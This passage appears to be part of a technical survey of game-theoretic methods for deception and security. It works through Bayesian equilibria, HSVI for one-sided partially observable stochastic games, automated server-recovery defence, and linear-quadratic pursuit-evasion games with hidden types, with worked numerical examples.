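Suppose the two types are equally likely and the defender restricts requests with probability x. An attacker expects (1 − x) − 3x = 1 − 4x from a request, and a legitimate user expects (1 − x) − x = 1 − 2x. In one equilibrium, x is 1/4, legitimate users always make a request, and attackers make one half the time. Both of the defender's actions then yield 0.25. In the other equilibria, the defender restricts requests with probability at least 1/2, which deters both attackers and legitimate users from making any.

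In the first equilibrium, the believed probability that the user is an attacker falls from 1/2 to 0.25/(0.25 + 0.5) = 1/3 after a request. It rises to 1 if there is no request, because a legitimate user would have made one.

### Why there is no guarantee of speed

Like the δ program, this one is not convex, so a solver can stop at a point that is not an equilibrium. The privilege example has one equilibrium with x = 1/4 and another with x = 1/2 in which nobody makes a request. Averaging them gives x = 3/8, with attackers making the request a quarter of the time and legitimate users half the time. At that x, attackers should never make a request and legitimate users always should, so the program's objective is 1/8, whereas it is zero at both equilibria.

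A fast general solver is unlikely, because with one stage and one type per player the program finds a Nash equilibrium of an ordinary two-player game, and finding one is PPAD-hard.

Repeatedly updating beliefs can also fail to converge when a PBNE exists, although Huang and Zhu write that no PBNE exists in that case. Suppose the defender responds after seeing the request, and a restricted request still gives a legitimate user a payoff of 0.5, so legitimate users always make it. The defender's best reply is to restrict the request if the probability of an attacker is above 1/3 and to permit it if the probability is below 1/3. Starting from a belief of 1/2, the defender restricts, so attackers make no request. The belief after a request then falls to 0 and the defender permits, so attackers start making requests and the belief returns to 1/2. This cycle never ends, although an equilibrium exists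 in which attackers make the request half the time and the defender restricts it with probability 1/4.

Huang and Zhu also introduce approximate equilibria because, they say, an exact one may not exist. But Kreps and Wilson's theorem guarantees an exact PBE in every finite game of this kind if strategies can depend on the whole history.

Another problem is that the program gives no weight to types with probability zero. In the first equilibrium above, the defender concludes that a user who made no request is an attacker. If a legitimate user made no request by mistake, the program would accept any later behaviour from that user and could assign the user the wrong value. The previous stage would then use this value to decide whether making a request is worthwhile. Calculating each type's best reply separately would avoid the error.

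Even a correct solution can mislead if the game has several equilibria. Another two-type game from Huang and Zhu is meant to show that information can hurt the player who has it. The types are equally likely, and player 1 chooses the row:

| | Type 1, a | Type 1, b | Type 2, a | Type 2, b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 10 | 18, 4 | 10, 10 | 18, 18 |
| B | 7, 19 | 17, 17 | 14, 18 | 20, 20 |

If neither player knows the type, B is better for player 1, and Huang and Zhu give (B, b) as the equilibrium, with 18.5 for each player. If player 1 knows the type and player 2 is aware of this, player 1 chooses A for type 1 and B for type 2. Player 2 then prefers a, which yields 14 instead of 12, and player 1 gets 12. But the original game has another equilibrium, (B, a), because player 2 also gets 18.5 from a when player 1 plays B without knowing the type. Player 1 gets 10.5 in that equilibrium. Knowing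 the type therefore hurts player 1 compared with (B, b) but helps compared with (B, a), so a program that returns a single equilibrium could support either conclusion.

### When the intruder sees everything

The other model is a *one-sided partially observable stochastic game*. At each stage, both players act simultaneously, and their actions and chance determine the next state. One player sees the state and everything that has happened, while the other sees only their own actions and a signal, such as an alert. A private type is the special case of a part of the state that never changes. The game is zero-sum and can last forever, but each stage counts only γ times as much as the one before, where γ is less than 1.

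This model originated in pursuit and evasion. In *Dynamic Programming for One-Sided Partially Observable Pursuit-Evasion Games*, Horák and Bošanský (2016) presented what they believed was the first algorithm that provably converges to the value of a pursuit-evasion game with hidden positions and an infinite horizon. The evader in these games sees the pursuers but is hidden from them. Real evaders rarely know so much, but the payoff a strategy guarantees against an opponent who sees everything is still guaranteed against one who sees less.

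Because the players move simultaneously, they may need to randomize. Suppose both players can move to any of three locations in every round. If the evader could see the pursuer's move first, it would never be caught. With simultaneous moves, a pursuer who chooses at random catches it with probability 1/3 in each round. If γ is 0.95 and a capture after t rounds is worth γᵗ, the game is worth about 0.86 to the pursuer. An earlier method for games with hidden information lists plans that don't randomize, and this game has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 of them for ten rounds. Horák and Bošanský avoid the list by describing each strategy only by its value.

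### Why the value curve bends one way

Suppose the uninformed player wants to maximize their payoff and fixes a strategy. The opponent knows the state s and chooses the best reply to that strategy from s onward. This reply does not depend on the uninformed player's belief b. If the resulting payoff is α(s), the strategy is worth

Σ b(s) · α(s)

This is linear in the belief. The list of numbers α(s), one for each state, is called an *α-vector*. The uninformed player picks the best strategy for each belief, so the value of the game is a maximum of linear functions and is therefore convex. If the uninformed player instead minimizes a cost, the value is a minimum of linear functions and is concave.

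For example, a defender must decide once whether to recover a server that is compromised with probability b. The defender loses 1 by leaving a compromised server alone, 0.5 by recovering a clean one, and nothing otherwise. The expected loss is b for leaving the server alone and 0.5(1 − b) for recovering it. The smaller of the two is a concave function of b that rises to 1/3 at b = 1/3 and then falls to zero at b = 1.

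The argument fails if the opponent does not know the state either. The best reply then depends on the belief, so the value of a fixed strategy is no longer linear. But a related result holds when both players have private information and all observations are public. In *Solving Partially Observable Stochastic Games with Public Observations*, Horák and Bosanský (2019) show that the value is then convex in the maximizing player's belief and concave in the minimizing player's. Their algorithm closely approximates the value of games with hundreds of states.

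### Solving one stage

The uninformed player's next belief depends on the informed player's strategy, which is the usual circularity between strategies and beliefs. For one stage, linear programming removes it. Suppose α-vectors already describe the value of the next stage. Let π(a′ | s) be the probability that the informed player takes action a′ in state s, and let T(o, s′ | s, a, a′) be the probability that signal o and next state s′ follow. The program chooses π to minimize V, the uninformed player's best payoff, subject to

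V ≥ Σ b(s) · π(a′ | s) · R(s, a, a′) + γ · Σ W(a, o), for every action a

W(a, o) ≥ Σ b(s) · π(a′ | s) · T(o, s′ | s, a, a′) · α(s′), for every a, o and α-vector

R is the immediate reward, and W(a, o) is the future value after signal o, weighted by the probability of o. Bayes' rule divides by that probability and the weighting multiplies by it, so it cancels. The informed player's probabilities π therefore never multiply another unknown.

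Repeating this calculation for all beliefs is called *value iteration*. Each repetition shrinks the largest error by a factor of γ, so the values converge from any starting point. But there are infinitely many beliefs, and the number of α-vectors can grow quickly.

### Squeezing the value between two bounds

*Heuristic search value iteration* (HSVI) improves the values only at beliefs that matter for the starting point. Smith and Simmons introduced it in 2004 for problems with one decision-maker. Horák, Bošanský and Pěchouček (2017), in *Heuristic Search Value Iteration for One-Sided Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, extended it to games as follows:

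1. Set the lower bound to what the uninformed player can guarantee by acting at random. Set the upper bound to what that player could get by seeing everything.
2. Simulate a game from the initial belief, with the informed player using the strategy that is best according to the lower bound. After each stage, move to the next belief at which the gap between the bounds contributes most to the uncertainty about the initial value.
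3. Stop when the remaining gaps are small enough. Later errors count for less, so the acceptable gap generally grows with each stage.
4. Go back through the visited beliefs and solve the one-stage game at each. This adds an α-vector to the lower bound and a point to the upper bound.
5. Repeat until the gap at the initial belief is at most ε.

The upper bound interpolates between known points, which works because a convex function never rises above a straight line between two of its points.

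For a player who minimizes a cost, the bounds swap roles, so α-vectors give the upper bound and interpolation between points gives the lower one. Suppose the defender with one server first considers only recovery. The upper bound is then 0.5(1 − b). The cost is zero when the defender is certain of the state, so interpolating between b = 0 and b = 1 gives a lower bound of zero. At b = 0.2 the gap is 0.4. Solving the problem there shows that leaving the server alone costs only 0.2, which adds a new α-vector and a new point. At b = 0.6 the upper bound is then 0.2 and the lower bound is 0.1. After another update at b = 1/3, the bounds are equal for every b.

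In a game, the informed player can also change strategy and lead the search to new beliefs arbitrarily close to old ones. To prevent an endless search, Horák and colleagues tighten the acceptable gap slightly so that each update settles a whole neighbourhood of beliefs. Finitely many such neighbourhoods cover all beliefs, so the algorithm must stop, although the number of neighbourhoods could be enormous.

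The experiments used HSVI with γ = 0.95, payoffs scaled to a range of 100, and a target gap of 1. In the search games, defenders guard two zones that an intruder must cross.

| Game | States | Transitions | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pursuit on a 3 × 3 grid | 143 | 2,671 | 9 seconds |
| Pursuit on a 3 × 6 grid | 1,299 | 34,807 | 3.5 hours |
| Search with three defenders | 4,656 | 121,239 | 27 minutes |
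| Search with two defenders | 964 | 9,633 | 3.5 hours |

The number of states does not determine how hard a game is to solve. With two defenders in the first zone instead of one, the game has almost five times as many states but is easier, because a single defender has a harder coordination problem. In patrolling games, HSVI always finished in under 12 minutes when defenders had three steps to reach an attacked location, but with four steps it solved only 60% of the hardest set within 10 hours.

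### Extensions of HSVI

*Solving Partially Observable Stochastic Shortest-Path Games* removes discounting from games in which the uninformed player incurs a cost at every step until reaching a target. Its version of HSVI repeatedly solves the game to a limited depth.

*Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* (2026) extends HSVI to games where the available actions vary. The uninformed player's available actions may depend only on what that player knows, since an action that was available only when an intruder was present would reveal the intruder. The paper notes that the worst-case bound becomes very conservative when γ is close to 1. With a payoff range of 100 and a target gap of 1, the standard bound allows a search at least 90 stages deep for γ = 0.95, but about 4,600 for γ = 0.999, the value the paper uses.

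If both players lack information, they may hold different beliefs about the state. In *HSVI can solve zero-sum Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, Delage, Dibangoye and colleagues (2022) rewrite such a game as an equivalent one to which a method like HSVI applies, and prove that the method reaches any desired precision in finite time. Work on the general problem continues in *ε-Optimally Solving Two-Player Zero-Sum POSGs* (2025), *An ε-Optimal Sequential Approach for Solving zs-POSGs* (2026) and *Conservative Policy Iteration For Zero-Sum POSGs* (2026).

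### Deciding when to recover servers

*Automated Security Response through Online Learning with Adaptive Conjectures* (Hammar, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies the one-sided model to a network of N servers. The state is the number of compromised servers. At each stage, the attacker either tries to compromise another server or waits, and the defender either recovers all the servers or waits. Recovery disrupts service, while the defender's loss from compromised servers grows with their number. Hammar and colleagues assume that the attacker sees the state, the alerts and the defender's past actions, because the attacker may be an insider, defenders rarely know what an attacker can see, and the assumption makes the game easier to solve.

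Suppose there is one server, and the defender believes it is compromised with probability 0.2. If it is clean, the attacker tries to compromise it with probability 0.5, and an attempt succeeds with probability 0.4. If the defender waits, the probability that the server is compromised at the next stage is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.36. An alert that is three times as likely on a compromised server as on a clean one then raises the belief to 0.36 × 3/(0.36 × 3 + 0.64), or about 0.63.

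With one server, some best replies depend on thresholds. The defender recovers the server when the belief reaches one threshold, and the attacker attacks a clean server only when the belief is below another. In an example that Hammar and colleagues solved with HSVI, the defender's expected cost was highest at a belief of about 0.35, not 0.5. This may be because, as in the one-decision example above, recovery is more likely to be worth its cost at higher beliefs.

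### Completing a Nash equilibrium

Hammar and colleagues also prove that the game has a PBE. Earlier results guarantee a Nash equilibrium for any initial belief. They start with such an equilibrium and, at each history it does not reach, replace its strategies with those of a Nash equilibrium of the game that starts there.

A similar replacement failed in Nguyen and colleagues' proof for general-sum games, because removing a senseless threat could make a player want to leave the original path. The zero-sum payoffs prevent this here. If the defender unexpectedly recovers the servers, the attacker now responds in the way that is worst for the defender, so the defender does no better by deviating than before the replacement.

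This argument works if every alert can occur in every state, because then only the defender's own actions can lead to an unreached history. If some alerts occur only after an attack and the attacker never attacks in equilibrium, an attack can also lead to an unreached history. The proof would then need a carefully chosen belief for the defender, because a defender who still thought the servers were clean might respond too weakly to deter the attack.

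Their definition of PBE is also somewhat loose. It requires a Nash equilibrium given the defender's belief at each history, so it does not test what the attacker would do in states that the defender considers impossible. HSVI guarantees even less, because it needs a small gap only at the initial belief and may leave large gaps at beliefs that optimal play never reaches.

### Learning with a model that may be wrong

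Hammar and colleagues measured how HSVI's running time changes with the numbers of servers and possible alert readings, and concluded that computing the equilibrium is generally intractable. Their test network has 64 servers and 26,178 possible alert readings. With only 100 α-vectors, each one-stage linear program would need about 5.2 million constraints of the second kind above. The belief has 64 dimensions, so even a coarse grid with steps of 0.1 would contain about 720 billion beliefs, compared with 11 for a single server.

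A second reason to abandon the equilibrium is that its model may be wrong, because networks change and defenders can misjudge an attacker. In 2017, for example, many organizations treated the NotPetya malware as ordinary ransomware, although its purpose was destruction.

Hammar and colleagues propose *conjectural online learning*. Each player keeps a probability distribution over possible models and updates it using Bayes' rule. At every stage, the player draws a model from this distribution, looks a few stages ahead as if that model were correct, and estimates later costs using a simple base strategy. If the true model stays the same, the probabilities concentrate on the models that best predict the observations, even if none is correct. In one test, every attack succeeded, but the defender considered only success probabilities up to 0.8.

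If the strategies converge, they form a *Berk–Nash equilibrium*, in which the players do their best given their models and limited lookahead, and the models fit the resulting observations as well as possible. The players' beliefs may still be wrong, so a player could gain by switching to a strategy they would choose only if their model were correct. The equilibrium is also a PBE if the models predict observations perfectly and the players look infinitely far ahead. Hammar and colleagues do not prove that the strategies always converge.

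The guarantee for short lookaheads is weak. If the model predicts the next ℓ stages correctly, the error in the strategy's cost is at most 2γ^ℓ/(1 − γ) times the error in the base strategy's cost. With γ = 0.95, this factor is 38 for one stage and about 24 for ten, and it first falls below 1 at 72 stages. Computing time grows exponentially with ℓ.

In tests, the method converged in 6.7 minutes when the defender considered two possible lookaheads for the attacker and one model, and in 194.6 minutes with four lookaheads and 192 models. *Fictitious play*, in which players repeatedly reply to each other's average past behaviour, came close to converging after about 4,800 minutes, and HSVI did not converge. Hammar and colleagues point out that these times are not directly comparable, because the other methods look for a Nash equilibrium.

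They also compared their method with Snort, a standard intrusion-prevention system, on a virtual copy of the network. Their method blocked about as much attack traffic as Snort set to act on medium-priority alerts, and as little legitimate traffic as Snort set to act on high-priority ones. It also adapted when the pattern of alerts changed. But the attacker in this test always attacked, so the test did not measure how the method would perform against an intruder who adapts to the defence.

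*Multi-Environment POMDPs* (2025) instead handles uncertainty about the model within a one-sided game. It looks for a strategy with the best worst-case performance across a finite set of models. The worst-case guarantee holds as long as the true model is in the set, whereas Hammar and colleagues' method is designed to keep working when it is not.

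## Deceptive pursuit and evasion with linear motion and quadratic costs

The network games above have finitely many states, such as the number of compromised servers. A drone's position varies continuously, so a program would have to approximate it with a grid, which quickly becomes too large. Two drones in a plane have four coordinates in total, and each drone may also have a belief about the other's type, so a grid with 100 values for each of these six numbers has 10¹² points.

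Huang and Zhu (2019), in *A Dynamic Game Framework for Rational and Persistent Robot Deception*, avoid the grid by assuming that motion is linear and costs are quadratic. In their main example, revised in 2021, an evader hides which of two harbours it is heading for, and a pursuer hides how well it can manoeuvre. The game has an exact solution if beliefs change independently of what the players do, but Huang and Zhu only approximate a solution when the players learn from each other's movements.

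### Motion, costs and beliefs

The model has N players and K stages. The state x lists the players' positions, and changes as follows:

x′ = A(θ)x + Σ Bⱼ(θⱼ)uⱼ + w

Here x′ is the next state, uⱼ is player j's control, such as a change in speed, and w is random noise with mean zero. The matrices A and Bⱼ can depend on the players' types θ. For example, a more manoeuvrable drone has a larger Bⱼ, so the same control moves it further.

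In each stage, player i pays

gᵢ = (x − x̂ᵢ)ᵀDᵢ(x − x̂ᵢ) + Σ uⱼᵀFᵢⱼuⱼ + a known constant

where x̂ᵢ is a reference state, such as being at the right harbour, and the matrices Dᵢ and Fᵢⱼ set the weights on distances and controls. All of these can depend on player i's type. Some weights can be negative, so an evader's cost can fall as the pursuer gets further away. The game does not have to be zero-sum.

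All players see the state, but they don't see each other's types. Let β be the list of every player's beliefs, for each type that player might have. The initial beliefs and the rules for updating them are common knowledge, so everyone can keep track of β. In equilibrium, type θᵢ of player i expects to pay the following from stage k onward:

Vᵢ,ₖ(β, x, θᵢ) = min over uᵢ of Σ lᵢ(θ₋ᵢ) · (gᵢ + E[Vᵢ,ₖ₊₁(β′, x′, θᵢ)])

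The sum runs over the other players' possible types, lᵢ is player i's belief about those types, and the expectation is over the noise. Like the backward pass of Vasal and colleagues, this recursion starts from the last stage and depends on the beliefs but not the history.

### A Riccati equation in one dimension

The advantage of quadratic costs is easiest to see with one player and no private information. Suppose a boat is x km from a harbour. At each stage it changes its distance from the harbour by u, at a cost of u², and at the end it incurs a cost equal to the square of the remaining distance. With one move left, it minimizes u² + (x + u)². The best move is u = −x/2, which halves the distance and gives a total cost of x²/2.

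The same calculation works at every earlier stage. If the cost from the next stage onward is s′ times the squared distance, the best move and the new coefficient are

u = −x · s′/(1 + s′) and s = s′/(1 + s′)

The equation for s is a *Riccati equation*. Solving it backward from s = 1 at the end gives 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. A boat that is 4 km away with three moves left therefore has a total cost of 4²/4 = 4. It moves 1 km each time and stops 1 km short. Noise would add a constant to the expected cost but would not change the best move.

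So one number per stage, s, describes the cost and the best action at every distance. With more dimensions, s becomes a matrix. For two drones in a plane, a quadratic function of the four coordinates has only 15 coefficients.

### When beliefs do not depend on actions

Now suppose an evader at position e on a line is bound for Calais, at −10, with probability b, and otherwise for Normandy, at 10. The evader and a pursuer at position p each have one move left and make it simultaneously. The evader pays the square of its move plus its squared final distance from its harbour, so it goes halfway there. The pursuer pays the square of its move plus its squared final distance from the evader, so it goes halfway to where it expects the evader to be:

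u = e/4 − p/2 + 2.5 − 5b

This is linear in the positions plus a constant, and the belief affects only the constant. If both drones are at 0 and b is 0.1, the pursuer moves 2 towards Normandy.

Suppose the evader also wants to stay away from the pursuer, so we subtract half the squared final distance between the drones from the evader's cost. Each player's best move now depends on the other's, and the pursuer's also depends on its belief. To find the equilibrium, we have to solve three linear equations together, one for the pursuer and one for each type of evader.

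With both drones at 0 and b = 0.1, the pursuer moves 2.29 towards Normandy, and an evader bound for Calais moves 7.43 towards Calais. If b is 0.9, the pursuer moves 2.29 towards Calais, and the same evader moves only 5.90. The evader has the same information in both cases, but the pursuer's belief differs. Huang and Zhu call this effect *cognitive coupling*.

Their theorem extends this calculation to any number of players, types and stages, provided that beliefs change independently of the players' actions. The equilibrium action is linear in the state plus a constant, and the cost is quadratic:

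Vᵢ = xᵀSᵢx + Nᵢᵀx + qᵢ

*Extended Riccati equations* determine the matrix Sᵢ, the vector Nᵢ and the number qᵢ from their values at the next stage. If player j's action is Ψⱼx plus a constant, the equation for Sᵢ is

Sᵢ = Dᵢ + E[(A + ΣBⱼΨⱼ)ᵀ S′ᵢ (A + ΣBⱼΨⱼ) + ΣΨⱼᵀFᵢⱼΨⱼ]

The expectation is over the other players' types, given player i's belief, and S′ᵢ is the average matrix at the next stage.

A unique equilibrium of this form exists if and only if two conditions hold at every stage, for every possible belief:

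- For each type of each player, the matrix Fᵢᵢ + BᵢᵀS′ᵢBᵢ is positive definite. This means that the player's cost curves upward in its own control, so there is a best action. In the example, the evader's coefficient is 1 + 1 − 0.5 = 1.5. If we subtracted more than twice the squared distance between the drones, the coefficient would be negative, and the evader could lower its cost without limit by fleeing ever further.
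- The linear equations for all the types' actions have exactly one solution.

The published equations seem to need a further assumption. In Huang and Zhu's model, the same noise affects both the state and the beliefs, but the equations leave out the terms that appear when the two are correlated. With those terms included, the action would still be linear plus a constant, but the constant would be different.

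A more serious limitation is that the beliefs need not follow Bayes' rule. One of Huang and Zhu's examples is a player with confirmation bias, whose belief in a certain type is always 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8. From 0.8 it stays the same with probability 0.9 and falls to 0.5 with probability 0.1, so the average next belief is 0.77. A player who uses Bayes' rule cannot expect their belief to fall on average, because that expectation would already be a reason to lower it.

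Huang and Zhu's definition of PBNE requires only that beliefs follow the update rule the modeller chooses. The theorem gives a PBE in the usual sense only if the movements players see contain no evidence about types. This is rarely true when different types move differently.

### Learning from movement

In the harder version of the game, players use Bayes' rule to learn from the positions they see. A player works out how likely a new position is for each type by predicting where that type would have moved and calculating how likely the noise is to account for the difference between the predicted and observed positions.

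Suppose an evader bound for Calais plans to move 1 km towards Calais in each stage, and an evader bound for Normandy plans to move 1 km the other way. The noise has a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.7 km. If the pursuer sees a move of exactly 1 km towards Calais, this is about twice as likely if the evader is bound for Calais. A pursuer who starts with a belief of 0.1 in Calais and sees five such moves updates it as follows:

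| Moves seen | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in Calais | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.78 |

Each move doubles the odds, from 1:9 at the start to 32:9 after five moves. The order of the evidence doesn't affect the final odds, so later observations can correct an error caused by unusual noise.

Huang and Zhu also argue that learning is efficient, because beliefs change more when they are further from the truth. This is correct for proportional changes, since the first move in the table multiplies the belief by 1.8 and the last by only 1.2. But the largest absolute change comes in the middle, and a pursuer who started with a belief of 0.01 would have reached only 0.24 after five moves.

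Learning makes the exact solution much harder to find. If the evader moves y km towards Normandy, the next belief in Calais is approximately

b′ = b / (b + (1 − b) · 2^y)

This is not a linear or quadratic function of the evader's position, so future costs, which depend on b′, are no longer quadratic and cannot be described by a fixed set of coefficients. The circularity between strategies and beliefs also returns, because the pursuer needs to know each type's strategy to interpret the evader's movement.

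However, the noise simplifies the game in one respect, because players never need an arbitrary off-path belief. Normally distributed noise can carry a drone anywhere, so no position is impossible for any type, and players attribute a strange movement to noise. Positions are continuous, so each exact one has probability zero, but Bayes' rule can use probability densities instead, which are always positive.

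This requires unbounded noise. If the noise in the example could never exceed 2 km, neither type could move 4 km in one stage, and a pursuer who saw such a move could not apply Bayes' rule. Players must also see only positions, because the noise would not hide a deviation if they saw each other's controls directly.

### Freezing beliefs and replanning

Huang and Zhu approximate the equilibrium with a *receding-horizon* method, in which players make a new plan at every stage:

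1. Assume that all beliefs will stay as they are now for the rest of the game.
2. Solve the extended Riccati equations backward from the last stage to the current one.
3. Play only the current stage's action.
4. Observe the new positions, update the beliefs by Bayes' rule, and return to step 1.

The method never has to solve the game for beliefs that do not occur. If there are N players with N₀ types each, planning at the first stage takes time

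O(K · max{N₀^(N+1)N², N₀⁴N⁴})

The first term in the maximum comes from updating beliefs over every combination of types, and the second from solving the linear equations for every type of every player. With two players and two types each, the terms are 32 and 256, so solving the equations takes longer. With ten players and ten types each, they are 10¹³ and 10⁸, so updating beliefs takes longer.

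Later plans are shorter because fewer stages remain. A 40-stage game requires 40 + 39 + … + 1 = 820 backward steps, so the work grows with the square of the number of stages. Memory use does not grow, because players can discard old beliefs.

### What freezing leaves out

A player who assumes that beliefs will never change has no reason to try to change them. The players therefore do not plan to signal, although they still learn from what they see.

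The loss can be large. In the example where the evader wants to avoid the pursuer, an evader bound for Calais has a last-stage cost of 45.1 if the pursuer assigns probability 0.9 to Calais, but only 14.6 if the pursuer assigns it 0.1. In a PBE, the evader would accept an extra cost of up to 30.5 in earlier stages to make that probability 0.1 instead of 0.9, whereas with frozen beliefs it would accept none.

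Huang and Zhu call the result "a reasonable approximation" of the PBNE action, but they give no bound on the error. Replanning lets players respond to new evidence, but they still compute each new plan without accounting for how actions affect beliefs.

Freezing also distorts the forecasts, because the recursion averages over the other players' types at every stage as if they were redrawn each time. Suppose the pursuer thinks both harbours are equally likely, and each type of evader moves 5 km towards its harbour in each of two stages. The evader ends up 10 km to one side or the other, so its squared distance from the starting point is 100 km². If its type were redrawn between stages, the two moves would cancel half the time, and the average squared distance would be only 50 km². The evader's average position is the starting point in both cases, so the distortion affects the predicted cost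 more than it affects the pursuer's action.

### Forty stages and two harbours

The main simulation has two drones in a plane and lasts 40 stages. Calais is at (−10, 10) and Normandy is at (10, 10). The evader is actually bound for Calais, and the pursuer tries to be close to it at the end to protect the harbour.

The evader's cost depends almost equally on its distances from the two harbours until the last stage, when only the distance from the true one counts. Penalizing both squared distances equally has the same effect as penalizing distance from the midpoint, so the evader first heads for a point between the harbours. It turns towards Calais about halfway through the game, because turning later would require controls with a higher cost.

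The evader hides its target because its cost function rewards an ambiguous path. Milzman and Maity (2026) criticize this approach in *On Type Deception in Linear-Quadratic Differential Games*, contrasting such hand-crafted costs with deception that arises because information is valuable. When beliefs are frozen, the evader has no reason to mislead the pursuer without these costs.

In the first experiment, the evader ignores the pursuer. The experiment varies how wrong the pursuer initially is about the evader's target, and the more wrong it is, the further it moves towards Normandy in the early stages. Its belief fluctuates while the evader's path is ambiguous, but it has corrected the error by around stage 16. It then tries to move in a straight line at a constant speed, like the boat in the one-dimensional example, and ends up close to the evader whatever its initial belief.

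Freezing beliefs probably doesn't make the pursuer perform worse in this experiment. The pursuer cannot influence what it will learn, because the evader does not react to it. With quadratic costs, the pursuer's best action depends only on its average forecast of the evader's path, and it cannot expect new evidence to raise or lower that average. This argument requires the two types of evader to differ only in their destination, and not in how strongly they correct their course. The experiment therefore tests Bayesian learning well, but it is a weak test of the frozen-belief approximation.

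Huang and Zhu compare their method with two simpler policies for the pursuer:

- *Direct following* moves the pursuer to wherever the evader was one stage earlier.
- The *conservative* policy waits until the pursuer has identified the target, and then heads for the place where it expects the evader to finish.

Both policies also bring the pursuer close to the evader by the end, but at a higher total cost. Direct following copies the evader's detours. The conservative policy avoids them by waiting, but this leaves less time to cover the distance. In the one-dimensional example, the cost for a boat 10 km from its harbour is about 2.4 if it starts with 40 moves left and 14.3 if it starts with six. In the simulation, the conservative policy has a higher cost than direct following if the pursuer identifies the target after stage 34. Huang and Zhu conclude that a pursuer should act on its current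 belief instead of waiting for certainty.

The conservative policy even has an unrealistic advantage, because Huang and Zhu count the target as identified from the first stage after which the pursuer's error stays below a threshold for the rest of the game. A real pursuer could not know at that stage that its belief would not change again. Still, both policies are easy to outperform. A better test of the approximation would measure how much each player could gain by deviating, as Chen and colleagues did for repeated security games.

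### When hiding information helps

In further experiments, the evader also tries to stay away from the pursuer, and gives this goal more weight over time. The evader takes a detour. A pursuer with a wrong initial belief strays less, and for less time, than in the first experiment. The pursuer can now also benefit from deception, because the evader reacts to what it believes about the pursuer's manoeuvrability.

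Huang and Zhu find that a less manoeuvrable pursuer benefits from being mistaken for a more manoeuvrable one, but not the other way round. They judge the benefit by how quickly and steadily the pursuer learns the evader's target. Deception works only if the types are hard to tell apart. The evader could not identify the pursuer's type within 40 stages when the less manoeuvrable type had a control coefficient of 0.3 and the other type had one between 0.26 and 0.36.

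In this experiment, the simulation gives the evader a wrong belief at the start, as if someone had planted false intelligence. The pursuer does not mislead the evader by its movements. With a common prior, neither side could choose the other's initial belief.

Huang and Zhu also vary the pursuer's initial belief, with and without learning. A larger initial error lowers the evader's cost if the pursuer does not learn, but raises it slightly if the pursuer does. When the pursuer initially gives the wrong harbour a probability below 0.35, learning reduces both players' costs. The game is not zero-sum, so both sides can save effort when the pursuer understands where the evader is going.

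To measure such effects, Huang and Zhu define the *price of deception*:

price of deception = (C_known + η) / (C_hidden + η)

C_known is a weighted average of the players' expected costs when everyone knows all the types, and C_hidden is the same average when types are private. The constant η prevents negative values. A higher price of deception is better, despite its name, and a value above 1 means that hiding the types lowers the average cost.

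The size of the ratio is harder to interpret. Suppose all the weight is on one player, whose cost falls from 10 to 5 when types are private. The price of deception is 2 if no player's cost is ever negative. But if the other player's cost can be as low as −20, η is 20 and the ratio is 30/25 = 1.2, although the first player's costs are the same.

In the simulations, the price of deception can exceed 1, which Huang and Zhu take as evidence that deception can benefit the deceived player as well as the deceiver. However, for this calculation they make the evader's target public and fix the evader's belief about the pursuer's manoeuvrability at the prior, so the evader never learns from the pursuer's movements. The result may therefore not hold in a PBE.

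### Keeping the incentive to deceive

Under stronger assumptions, linear-quadratic games can retain the signalling that is lost when beliefs are frozen. One option is to replace the two possible harbours with a normally distributed type. Suppose the evader's target is a point on a line, with a prior mean of 0 and a variance of 100. The evader moves a tenth of the way from 0 to its target, plus noise with a variance of 1. If the pursuer sees a move of y, its belief about the target then has a mean of 5y and a variance of 50. The mean is linear in the observation and the variance does not depend on it, so the equations can stay linear and quadratic.

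*Signaling equilibria for dynamic LQG games with asymmetric information* (2016) uses this property in a game where two players' types change over time. Under certain conditions, it finds a PBE in which each player's action is linear in their type and the beliefs stay normally distributed. A backward recursion reduces the search to a matrix equation for each possible set of variances. Solving it still means finding strategies and beliefs together, but there are far fewer unknowns than in a search over general strategies.

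Milzman and Maity also give the evader two types but assume that the game is zero-sum. The types differ in how effectively they can move in each direction, and the pursuer sees the motion without noise. Both types move identically at first, so the pursuer learns nothing about the type. At a chosen *revelation time* they begin to move differently, and the pursuer immediately knows the type.

The method solves this game backward with nested Riccati equations. For each type, it first solves the game that follows revelation, which has no private information. It then averages the two resulting costs, weighted by the prior, and uses the average as the final cost of the first phase, which has its own Riccati equation. This leaves a single number to choose, the revelation time, for example by trying many values.

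In Milzman and Maity's example, each type is 1.5 times as effective as the other along one axis. To match the other type's motion along that axis, the weaker type needs 1.5 times the control, which multiplies its control cost by 2.25. The pursuer is much more effective than the evader in the first half of the game and less effective in the second. Despite the extra control cost, the evader did best by hiding its type for part of the game in all four versions they tested. The more suddenly the advantage changed sides, the closer the best time to reveal its type was to the change.

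This deception results from the value of information, without a special reward for ambiguity. But the solution is only a candidate PBE. Without noise, the evader can move in a way that neither type should, and Bayes' rule then doesn't determine the pursuer's belief. Milzman and Maity avoid this problem by restricting the evader's strategies. They leave open whether an evader who knows its type would prefer to stop imitating the other type earlier. Other methods for zero-sum linear-quadratic games also include signalling.

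All these models assume the players see the same positions or actions. If each player has only its own noisy measurements, it must also estimate what the other player has estimated. In *Best Response Dynamics for Zero-Sum Dynamic Games with Partial-Asymmetric Information*, Guan, Shames and Summers (2026) study this problem in a chase between two spacecraft that can interfere with each other's sensors. They start with a second player who does nothing, then repeatedly compute each player's best linear reply to the other.

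The first reply needs an estimate of the spacecraft's relative position and velocity, which is six numbers. The next also needs an estimate of the other player's estimate, which makes twelve, and each further reply adds six more. This is the infinite regress that Harsanyi's types remove. In the simulations, however, the value of the game settled after a few replies, because higher-order estimates had little effect on the chase. Guan and colleagues assume that both players know all the parameters of the game. With private types, each player would need a separate series of estimates for every possible type, a problem Guan and colleagues leave to future work.

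## Zero-sum pursuit with one hidden target

When the players in a linear-quadratic chase assume that beliefs will never change, the evader has no reason to mislead the pursuer. We can let beliefs change, so that the evader has a reason to mislead, and still compute a solution if the game is zero-sum and only one player has a private type. An evader with two possible targets then never needs to randomize between more than two actions at a time, even if it can accelerate in any direction. The idea behind this result comes from work on repeated games in the 1960s.

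### Revealing nothing, everything or something

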